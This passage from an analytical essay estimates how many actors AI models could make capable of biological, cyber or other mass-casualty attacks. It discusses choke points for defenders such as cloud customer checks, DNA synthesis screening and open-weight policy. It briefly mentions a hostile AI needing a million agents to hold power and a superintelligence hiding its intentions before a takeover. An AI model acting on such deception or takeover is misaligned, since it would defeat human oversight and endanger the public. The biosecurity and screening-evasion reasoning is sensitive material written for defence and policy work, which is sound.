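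Each share is a fraction of the actors who remain after the earlier requirements are applied. Each kind of attack needs its own calculation, because a requirement that stops almost everyone from building a nuclear bomb may stop nobody from breaking into a hospital's network.

### Multiplying the shares

Take an illustrative case with invented figures, in which a million actors have access to a model.

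| Requirement | Share, if unrelated | Actors left | Share, if they go together | Actors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Skill | 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 25,000 |
| Organisation | 0.1 | 500 | 0.5 | 12,500 |

If skilled people are no more likely than anyone else to have the materials or the organisation, 500 actors remain. If half of the skilled people have the materials, and half of those also have the organisation, 12,500 remain, or 25 times as many. The real number is probably between the two. A virologist usually has a laboratory, supplier accounts and colleagues, so figures for the general public would badly understate what virologists can get. But most colleagues would report an attacker rather than help, so a laboratory job doesn't provide the organisation an attack needs.

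If computing became free, the share of people who can afford it would rise from 0.5 to 1. That would at most double the count, to 1,000 or 25,000, as long as people who can't afford computing now are no more likely than others to meet the other requirements. Giving everyone the skill could increase the count more, because the share of people who have it would rise from 0.1 to 1. The count would rise tenfold if the requirements were unrelated, but by less if people who met one were more likely to meet the others, because many of the newly skilled people would lack materials and organisation.

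Cheaper inference matters most when the cost of computing rules out more actors than any other requirement. Running a thousand agents on long tasks for a year costs about $50 million. Suppose an attack needs that many agents and there are a million actors to start with. If one in 1,000 can pay, and the shares who meet the other three requirements are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, then 25 actors remain. Free computing could raise that number to 25,000.

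The formula leaves out actors who work together. Someone with money and someone with skill may succeed as a team even if each would fail alone, if they can find and trust each other. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, recruited its chemists.

### What a lower price does

Computing will get cheaper gradually, so it matters how many more actors can pay at each lower price. A common model is a power law, in which the number of actors with at least c dollars to spend is proportional to c^(−a), and a larger a means that big budgets are rarer. If the required budget falls tenfold, the number who can pay rises by a factor of 10^a, which is 10 when a = 1 and about 32 when a = 1.5. Economists often find that a is around 1.5 for large personal fortunes, but nobody seems to have measured it for would-be attackers.

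If the cost of the thousand agents fell from $50 million to $5 million, the 25 capable actors would become 250 with a = 1, or about 790 with a = 1.5. After another tenfold fall, there would be 2,500 or 25,000. At the recent rate of decline, the two falls together would take two to three years. These figures assume that actors who can newly afford the computing are as likely as richer ones to meet the other requirements, which is probably too pessimistic.

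The effect is much smaller when computing is only part of the cost. If a plot costs $1 million and $100,000 of that is computing, free computing cuts the required budget by a tenth and increases the number of actors who can afford it by 11 to 17 per cent.

The power law also fails at low prices, because most people can already pay. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that equipment for one kind of biological attack costs between $10,000 and $100,000, and that about 60 per cent of people with relevant degrees could afford it. Making the equipment free would therefore increase the number who could afford it by at most two-thirds.

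The time an attack requires reduces the number of actors, much as the money does. Righetti estimates from case studies of terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32 per cent would continue for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year. This is a power law with a = 1. If a model cut the work from a year to three months, four times as many people would persist long enough to finish, even if the model did nothing to help those who were already willing to spend a year.

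### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

A state, a cult and a lone student have very different chances of success, and a single success rate for all actors hides those differences. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020, *Health Security*) uses a "risk chain" model to work out which kind of actor is the most likely source of a biological attack. In the model, an actor who intends to attack must pass N steps to succeed. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power in an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest to near one for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The steps are independent, so passing one does not change an actor's chance of passing the next.

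If an attack happens, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of required steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors | Weak actors' share |
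|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 2% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 99% |

If a model takes over two of the five steps, the expected number of successes rises from 6 to 17, and weak actors now account for most of them.

The example also shows how an average pass rate can mislead. About 10 per cent of all the actors pass the first step. If 10 per cent of the remainder passed each later step, the expected number of successes after five steps would be 0.1. The actual number is 6, because almost everyone left by the fifth step is strong, and 79 per cent of them pass it.

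Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits the number of actors most. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that the hardest step in causing a global catastrophe with a newly designed organism is finding out whether it will spread in the outside world, which neither calculation nor laboratory work can establish. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. He concludes that only well-resourced groups that intend harm could manage it, and that their programmes would be large enough for intelligence agencies to detect.

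He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he thinks believe that weak actors pose most of the danger. But they conclude the opposite for long chains, and one very hard step fits their model well. His case is weaker on the size of the step, which he infers from general principles and does not measure.

An attacker could also skip the testing. Montague replies that an untested new organism would probably not spread at all, and that doctors could fight a known disease with existing vaccines, tests and experience. This is a good reason to doubt that an untested attack could reach Bostrom's threshold. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that one could reach California's, because an outbreak could pass that threshold long before a vaccination campaign took effect.

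The essay *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii* attributes most of the risk to the many people who have few resources. It argues that past attacks have been rare mostly because technology was limited, and expects plenty of people to be willing once the means are widely available. Cassidy Nelson, who built the risk chain model with Anders Sandberg, has more recently argued against concentrating on such people. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, warn that the attention paid to lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the essay is about a future in which an attack takes fewer steps, while Nelson and Hersman are concerned with actors who can already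 complete most of the steps.

### A count for one kind of attack

Righetti's count is one of the few that use estimates for real people. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic with a known virus, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. He starts with the people who have enough money, then estimates how many of them could make the virus in a laboratory, and how many of those could also get supplies, set up a working laboratory, avoid the police and release the virus.

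| Group | People with enough money | Succeed in the laboratory | Then overcome the practical obstacles | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 |
| Other science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 |

These best guesses give 97,500 capable actors. Righetti's simulations, which let every figure vary, give a central estimate of 89,000, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000. The central estimate is about one in 2,500 of the people with enough money.

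The shares for practical obstacles apply only to actors who have already managed the laboratory work, as the formula requires. Comparisons with past plots suggested that about 20 per cent of beginners would overcome these obstacles. Righetti raised the figure because a beginner who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually able or persistent. He notes that the adjustment would be unjustified if success in the laboratory were mostly luck.

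The shares of people who could do the laboratory work are the least certain part of the count, because the experts Righetti interviewed disagreed widely about how hard that work is. He wrote before the Active Site trial, in which 6.6 per cent of beginners with only the internet to help them completed the three core tasks. That is well above his estimate of 1 per cent for graduates, but the trial left out much of the work a real attacker would face.

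Righetti then imagines a model that enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make such a virus within three months, and also helps them plan the attack. He assumes it would help the other groups too. The central estimate rises elevenfold, to 981,000 capable actors. Six experts who reviewed the calculation gave lower figures, with medians of 75,000 now and 350,000 with such a model.

### How often people try

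Most capable actors do not want to kill anyone, and the historical record gives only a rough idea of how many do. Righetti cites a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 (45 per cent) succeeded. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, and people seeking biological weapons in 26 of 130. The true success rates are probably lower, because failed attempts are easier to miss.

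Obtaining a weapon is also far from enough to kill many people. Biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 letter attacks.

There is hardly any record of terrorists trying to start an epidemic. A researcher who reviewed past cases for Righetti found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have tried if they had been able to. Righetti converts this to about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Because attempts at epidemic terrorism may go unreported, he compares this with publicly known plots to kill American presidents, which suggest a rate nearer 0.1 per million. For one toxin, public records show about eight incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told him the true number was above ten a year.

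He uses rates of 0.3 attempts per million people a year for biologists with doctorates, 0.03 for other science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. He gives biologists the highest rate because they know the option exists and are more likely to succeed. The man the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, worked on anthrax. One case is weak evidence for a tenfold difference between biologists and other science graduates, even though that difference has a large effect on the results.

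The expected number of successful releases is the number of capable actors times the share who try each year. With Righetti's best guesses, biologists with doctorates are a fifth of the capable actors but account for about three-quarters of the expected releases. In the scenario with the helpful model, they are about 3 per cent of the capable actors and account for a fifth of the expected releases. Weaker actors then account for most of the expected releases, as Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts when steps become easier.

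Righetti gives each release about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The annual probability of such an epidemic is then 0.15 per cent at present and 1.05 per cent with the model. The risk rises sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. The uncertainty grows at every stage, with the reviewers' ranges typically spanning a factor of ten for the number of capable actors, a hundred for the annual risk and a thousand for expected deaths.

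Motive may also change as the task gets easier. Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for people without doctorates in his AI scenario, reasoning that more of them would try something that seemed likely to work. The effects of the two changes multiply. If 10 per cent of science graduates could succeed in the laboratory, with motive unchanged, he would expect fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. If their rate of attempts rose to one per million, with skill unchanged, he would expect fewer than 33,000. With both changes, he would expect more than 100,000.

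In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković similarly argues that a society can add to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them, through repression, or reduce it through deradicalisation. His main example is a character in a novel, so the suggestion is plausible but doesn't have much evidence behind it. Still, it is a reason not to treat the rate of attempts as a constant of human nature.

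*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates the rate of extreme attacks differently. It assumes about one biological attack a year and a power law for casualties, then extrapolates from the small attacks on record to ones that would threaten humanity. This avoids guessing at anyone's motives, but the recorded attackers had no capable model to help them, so the estimate would miss any change such models make in who can attack.

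### Does "far fewer" mean "safe"?

If n actors each have a probability p of carrying out a successful attack in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one success in t years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). Applied to the two illustrative counts over 20 years, it gives:

| Capable actors | p = one in a million | p = one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 63% |
| 12,500 | 22% | Almost certain |

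Cutting the number of actors from a million to 500 makes the world fairly safe if the remaining 500 are like the general public. But if each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding each year, the world is still in great danger.

The share of capable people who intend harm depends on why they became capable. Virologists acquire their skill to do a job, so nearly all of them are harmless, and a rate close to one in a million may be about right. Hardly anyone acquires thousands of explosive drone payloads or a secret nerve agent plant without meaning to use them or threaten someone with them. When the scarce requirement is something people gather only for an attack, there may be very few capable actors, and a very high share of them may have bad intentions.

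*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies this kind of reasoning to the survival of civilisation. Its model has one parameter for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and another for the psychology of its people. Using data from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, Sotos calculates a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilisation, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology.

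If 12,500 people were each able to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year, civilisation's median survival time would be about 55 years. With 500 people, it would be nearly 1,400 years.

Sotos's result depends on who counts as capable. Righetti counts 89,000 people who could make a known virus, and an epidemic in his model kills 2.5 million people on average. That is 50,000 times California's threshold but about a five-hundredth of Bostrom's, so most of these people could not end civilisation. Sotos calculates that only one civilisation in 10^24 would be left after 80 median lifetimes. That is the result of halving the number 80 times, so the danger in his model never declines, whereas real societies would respond to a first attack with better defences.

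A small group of strong actors may be easier to deter than a large group of weak ones. A government has territory, cities and leaders who want to stay in power, so other states can threaten it with retaliation. Bostrom says a handful of actors being able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to. But strategic incentives can make ordinary leaders willing to do what otherwise only very unusual people would do. If leaders can survive only by striking first, fear alone may be enough to make them strike. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* finds no evidence that any state has tried to build a biological weapon capable of threatening humanity's existence, but warns that deterrence could give states a reason to try in a less stable world.

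Deterrence also works badly on people who expect to die or want the world to end. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders attacked the Tokyo subway when they already knew the police were coming.

If an attack requires a group, lone actors are ruled out, and those who remain may be easier to find. Research that Righetti cites found that lone terrorists in the United States went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. States are an exception, because they can hide a programme behind military secrecy and control the police who might investigate it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its scale only when scientists began to defect in 1989.

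Secrecy hinders strong actors too. In a summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on weapons programmes, the blogger eukaryote explains that secrecy forces senior managers to trust their subordinates' results. A hidden programme can therefore run for years on results that nobody outside the laboratory has checked.

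## Who would a defence have to watch?

If most would-be attackers lack computing, skill or materials, defenders can watch the suppliers of those things instead of everyone who has a model. Far fewer people order synthetic DNA or rent hundreds of AI chips than could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Watching suppliers works best when there are few of them and they can tell from an order what the customer is planning.

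### Chips and cloud computing

AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Many more companies rent the chips out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the general cloud market, and a large number of smaller firms, called neoclouds, specialise in AI.

American cloud companies have no general duty to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify their foreign customers, which its Bureau of Industry and Security compared to checks already made in other industries. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the rule as unfinished. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large model useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department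 Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. They would not have had to report a customer for renting a server to run an existing model.

A rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is aimed mainly at China. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could rent them in other countries, a loophole described in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Anyone exporting such chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. That is about 760 H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each, or a few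 hundred newer chips.

A thousand agents on long tasks would need about 800 B300s, which is well over that threshold, while the single eight-chip server that holds K3.1 Pro would be far below it. But a gang based in a country without an embargo could rent as many chips as it could afford.

Congress is considering several other measures against China. A bill on remote access has passed the House, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, though this wouldn't show what they are being used for. The industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a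 congressman says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections under the bill need not be random and that the government would have a year to impose the first requirements.

Some companies are checking customers anyway. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips. The cloud company Bitdeer has tightened identity checks on all its customers, according to *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (EconoTimes). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants the government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop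 AI and to report suspicious behaviour, according to *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026).

Even perfect identity checks would miss many harms, because an attacker may need very little computing. No participant in the Active Site trial used more than $14 worth of tokens. Puri's simulated campaigns needed less computing than some ordinary business tasks. A cloud company that knows who rented a server still can't tell whether the model on it is helping a vaccine researcher or an attacker, unless it reads the customer's work.

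Computing is a better choke point for efforts that need many copies. A thousand long-task agents would require about 800 of the newest chips, and few customers rent that many. A hostile AI system might need a million such agents to hold power alone, which would require about 800,000 chips. Providers would have to share information to notice a customer who rented from several of them at once. Falling prices will weaken this check. If they keep falling at the recent rate, the work of a thousand agents will cost about as much in two years as renting one to four servers does today.

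*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) makes a similar argument about training. It cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. If so, a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute, such as California's, will miss increasingly capable models.

### Synthetic DNA

An order for DNA reveals much more than an order for computing, because it includes a sequence, which can show directly that the customer wants part of a dangerous virus. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

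About 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. Many still don't screen properly, partly because they pay for the checks while everyone else gets most of the benefit. The cost is small, though. In a study cited by IFP, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

In IFP's model of how attackers choose suppliers, screening achieves almost nothing if only 10 or 20 per cent of companies do it, because attackers can go elsewhere. The benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60 per cent of companies screen, and becomes substantial at about 70 to 80 per cent. The benefit depends on attackers not knowing which companies screen. IFP compares the effect to that of hidden radio trackers in cars. Thefts fell sharply in American cities that introduced them, although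 fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. The comparison is imperfect because a car thief steals repeatedly and will eventually take a car with a tracker, whereas someone planning a mass killing may need only one delivery and may not fear arrest.

Reporting suspicious orders matters as much as refusing them. If 80 per cent of companies screened orders and each caught 90 per cent of dangerous ones, a company chosen at random would stop a dangerous order 72 per cent of the time. If refusal had no other consequence, an attacker who tried five times would have an 81 per cent chance of getting at least one order through. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would be 28 per cent.

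Under the American screening policy of November 2026, flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, but the policy applies only to buyers with federal research money. NTI notes that companies with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's testing work depends on funding. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) add that the policy doesn't cover DNA machines already in use, and that microbes can be altered without synthetic DNA.

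A law covering every American supplier would reach only a quarter of the world's providers of gene-length DNA. Laws in the United States, China and the European Union together would reach about 69 per cent, just short of the range where IFP expects a substantial benefit. American rules can also influence foreign suppliers through their customers. One German company adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. But certification may make it easier to identify companies that do not screen, reducing the uncertainty that IFP wants to preserve. Hopkins is also concerned that the companies may gain too much influence over their regulators.

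Screening would mainly catch people trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence. It would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, which grew natural bacteria, or the 2001 anthrax letters. IFP says there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, so the case for screening depends on what AI and cheaper biology may soon make possible.

### Controlled materials

Four organisations, based in Russia, China, France and Britain, do nearly all of the world's commercial uranium enrichment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. These controls work well against groups that would have to buy or make fissile material, but less well against thieves and against states willing to build a secret plant or leave the treaty.

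The chemical industry has far more suppliers to watch. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, governments must declare plants that handle certain chemicals and open them to inspection. Many governments also require licences to export the most important precursors. But a seller may have no reason to suspect a small order from what looks like a normal business.

For drones, controlling explosives would work better than controlling the aircraft, which millions of people buy for fun or work. None of these controls would help against fraud, propaganda or most cyberattacks, which require no controlled materials.

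### Operators of infrastructure

An attacker who wants to disable a hospital, power company or water supplier has to get past its defences. These organisations can watch their own networks without watching the public, and this works wherever the attacker's computing comes from. Britain's NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-driven attacks it had seen in autumn 2026.

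The United States alone has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, many with little money for security. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires operators in important sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. American rules vary by sector. Starks (2026) reports in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* that biotechnology has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own. A bipartisan bill would direct the cybersecurity agency CISA to help protect the industry, whose suppliers carry out many of the checks meant to prevent biological attacks.

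### How much time defenders have

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of the falling cost of training a model to a given ability. More groups can afford a model with that ability (the access effect), and each group can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest investors therefore tend to stay ahead and to encounter dangerous abilities first.

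Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, use the term "critical period" for the time before poorer groups catch up. In that time, the leading companies can warn governments and use their better models to build defences. Anthropic and OpenAI did something like this when they found weaknesses in encryption and told the American government before announcing them.

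The argument gives good reason to expect some warning, but it may not be enough. It assumes that poorer groups have to train their own models, and Heim and Pilz acknowledge that publishing a model's weights removes that need. With open-weight models only three to seven months behind, the critical period is short, and governments move more slowly. The White House issued its DNA screening policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order, and the policy will not take full effect for almost another year.

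Defenders have more time when a harm also needs a lot of inference. Running a thousand long-task agents for a year now costs $50 million. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, that will drop to $1 million, which a rich gang could afford, in about 1.7 to 2.4 years. Adding half a year for an open-weight model to catch up gives defenders two to three years of warning. They don't get this extra time if the harm needs only a few answers.

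Heim and Pilz also note that specialised biological models may become dangerous with little computing power for training, so a large investor might not discover the danger first. And in fields that favour attackers, a better model may not provide a defence. For example, it could help design a vaccine within the critical period, but making and delivering billions of doses would take much longer.

### Waiting for the first incident

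The blogger Scott Alexander thinks governments will act in time even if they prepare badly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he argues that people resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after one. He therefore opposes spending political capital on banning open weights now. He argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one will make governments panic. He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

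Alexander gives the strongest counterargument himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt while AI is still only slightly helpful. But he thinks AI will probably make attacks more frequent, and that hacking will get governments' attention even if biological attacks don't become more frequent.

If r attempts happen at random each year, the chance of at least one in w years is 1 − e^(−rw). AISI found that the length of cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. If the effectiveness of attacks doubled at the same rate, going from twice to a thousand times as effective would take about 3.5 years. Nobody knows whether biological attacks would follow that pace, so the table also gives two shorter periods.

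| Attempts | Chance of one in 6 months | In 1 year | In 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 15 years | 3% | 6% | 21% |
| One a year | 39% | 63% | 97% |
| Two a year | 63% | 86% | Over 99% |

Righetti's researcher found roughly one science graduate every 15 years who might have tried to start an epidemic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes one biological attack a year, counting attacks of any kind. Alexander's argument is therefore fairly strong if any biological attack would serve as a warning, but weak if governments wait for an attempted epidemic. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI.

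Hacking provides many more incidents, and the AI-driven attacks of autumn 2026 were an early test of whether such incidents would lead to a ban on open weights. Governments responded with warnings, but the main new American computing rule that November was about China. It also formally removed an unenforced export control on model weights, which had never covered published weights. According to Alexander, over a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed a letter supporting open weights. But he predicts a ban only after billions of dollars of damage, and nobody has published a total that large for these attacks, so the lack of a ban does not contradict his prediction.

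The response to COVID-19 is a reason to doubt that disasters lead to the right reforms. The pandemic killed millions of people and governments spent enormous sums fighting it, yet nearly seven years after it began, the United States still has no law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders.

A late ban would also leave existing copies in circulation. That might be tolerable if the model in the first incident was only slightly dangerous, though better software and cheaper computing would keep making it more useful. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban could penalize their use but couldn't stop their release.

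### Would supplier checks avoid mass surveillance?

Suppliers' checks on their customers still intrude on privacy. DNA companies may look at a customer's employer, publications and whether the customer is on a sanctions list, and keep the records for years. But these checks mostly affect laboratories, which are used to regulation. Identity checks on all cloud customers would affect far more people and reveal less about their intentions. A rule that applied only to customers renting hundreds of chips would be much less intrusive and would still cover the efforts that computing checks are best at catching.

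Watching everyone who has a model would be far worse. Suppose a million people have a dangerous model and 100 of them intend harm. A surveillance system that classified 99 per cent of each group correctly would flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. It would also have to monitor what people did on their own computers. Bostrom describes an extreme version, in which everyone wears a device that constantly sends video and sound to a monitoring centre.

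When defenders lose one choke point, they can sometimes move to another. If laboratories switch from DNA companies to benchtop synthesisers, IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* suggests security certification for the machines and screening for both the machines and their chemical supplies. It also says modern cryptography could allow central screening even for machines kept offline. Computing is harder to replace as a choke point, because if a dangerous model ran on a single gaming card, millions of people would already own the hardware.

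If no supplier were left to check, governments could still try to control the models. Only a few companies release open-weight models close to the frontier, so testing their models before release would be much less intrusive than monitoring the people who download them. Since release can't be undone, waiting for proof of harm could be a serious mistake. Heim and Pilz argue that governments should act early against abilities that are inherently hard to defend against, and prepare ways to delay their spread, including tighter control of computing.

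The case against broader control is partly about power. Alexander argues that only open weights let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms. Kembery warns that excessive regulation could concentrate power and impose some people's values on others. Restricting weights would also do little to constrain the companies and governments that can afford a million copies, who are best placed to use AI for lasting control over a society. It would also take useful tools away from defenders, including organisations that can't send sensitive data to an AI company.

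Blocking a model's release is easier to justify if the model would help people start a pandemic than if it writes convincing scams. Fraud grows gradually, so banks can adapt, whereas a disease could spread around the world before governments had time to respond. A government could therefore require developers to test whether their models would help someone cause a pandemic, and block only the models that fail. But it would need China's cooperation for the rule to cover most of the leading open-weight models.
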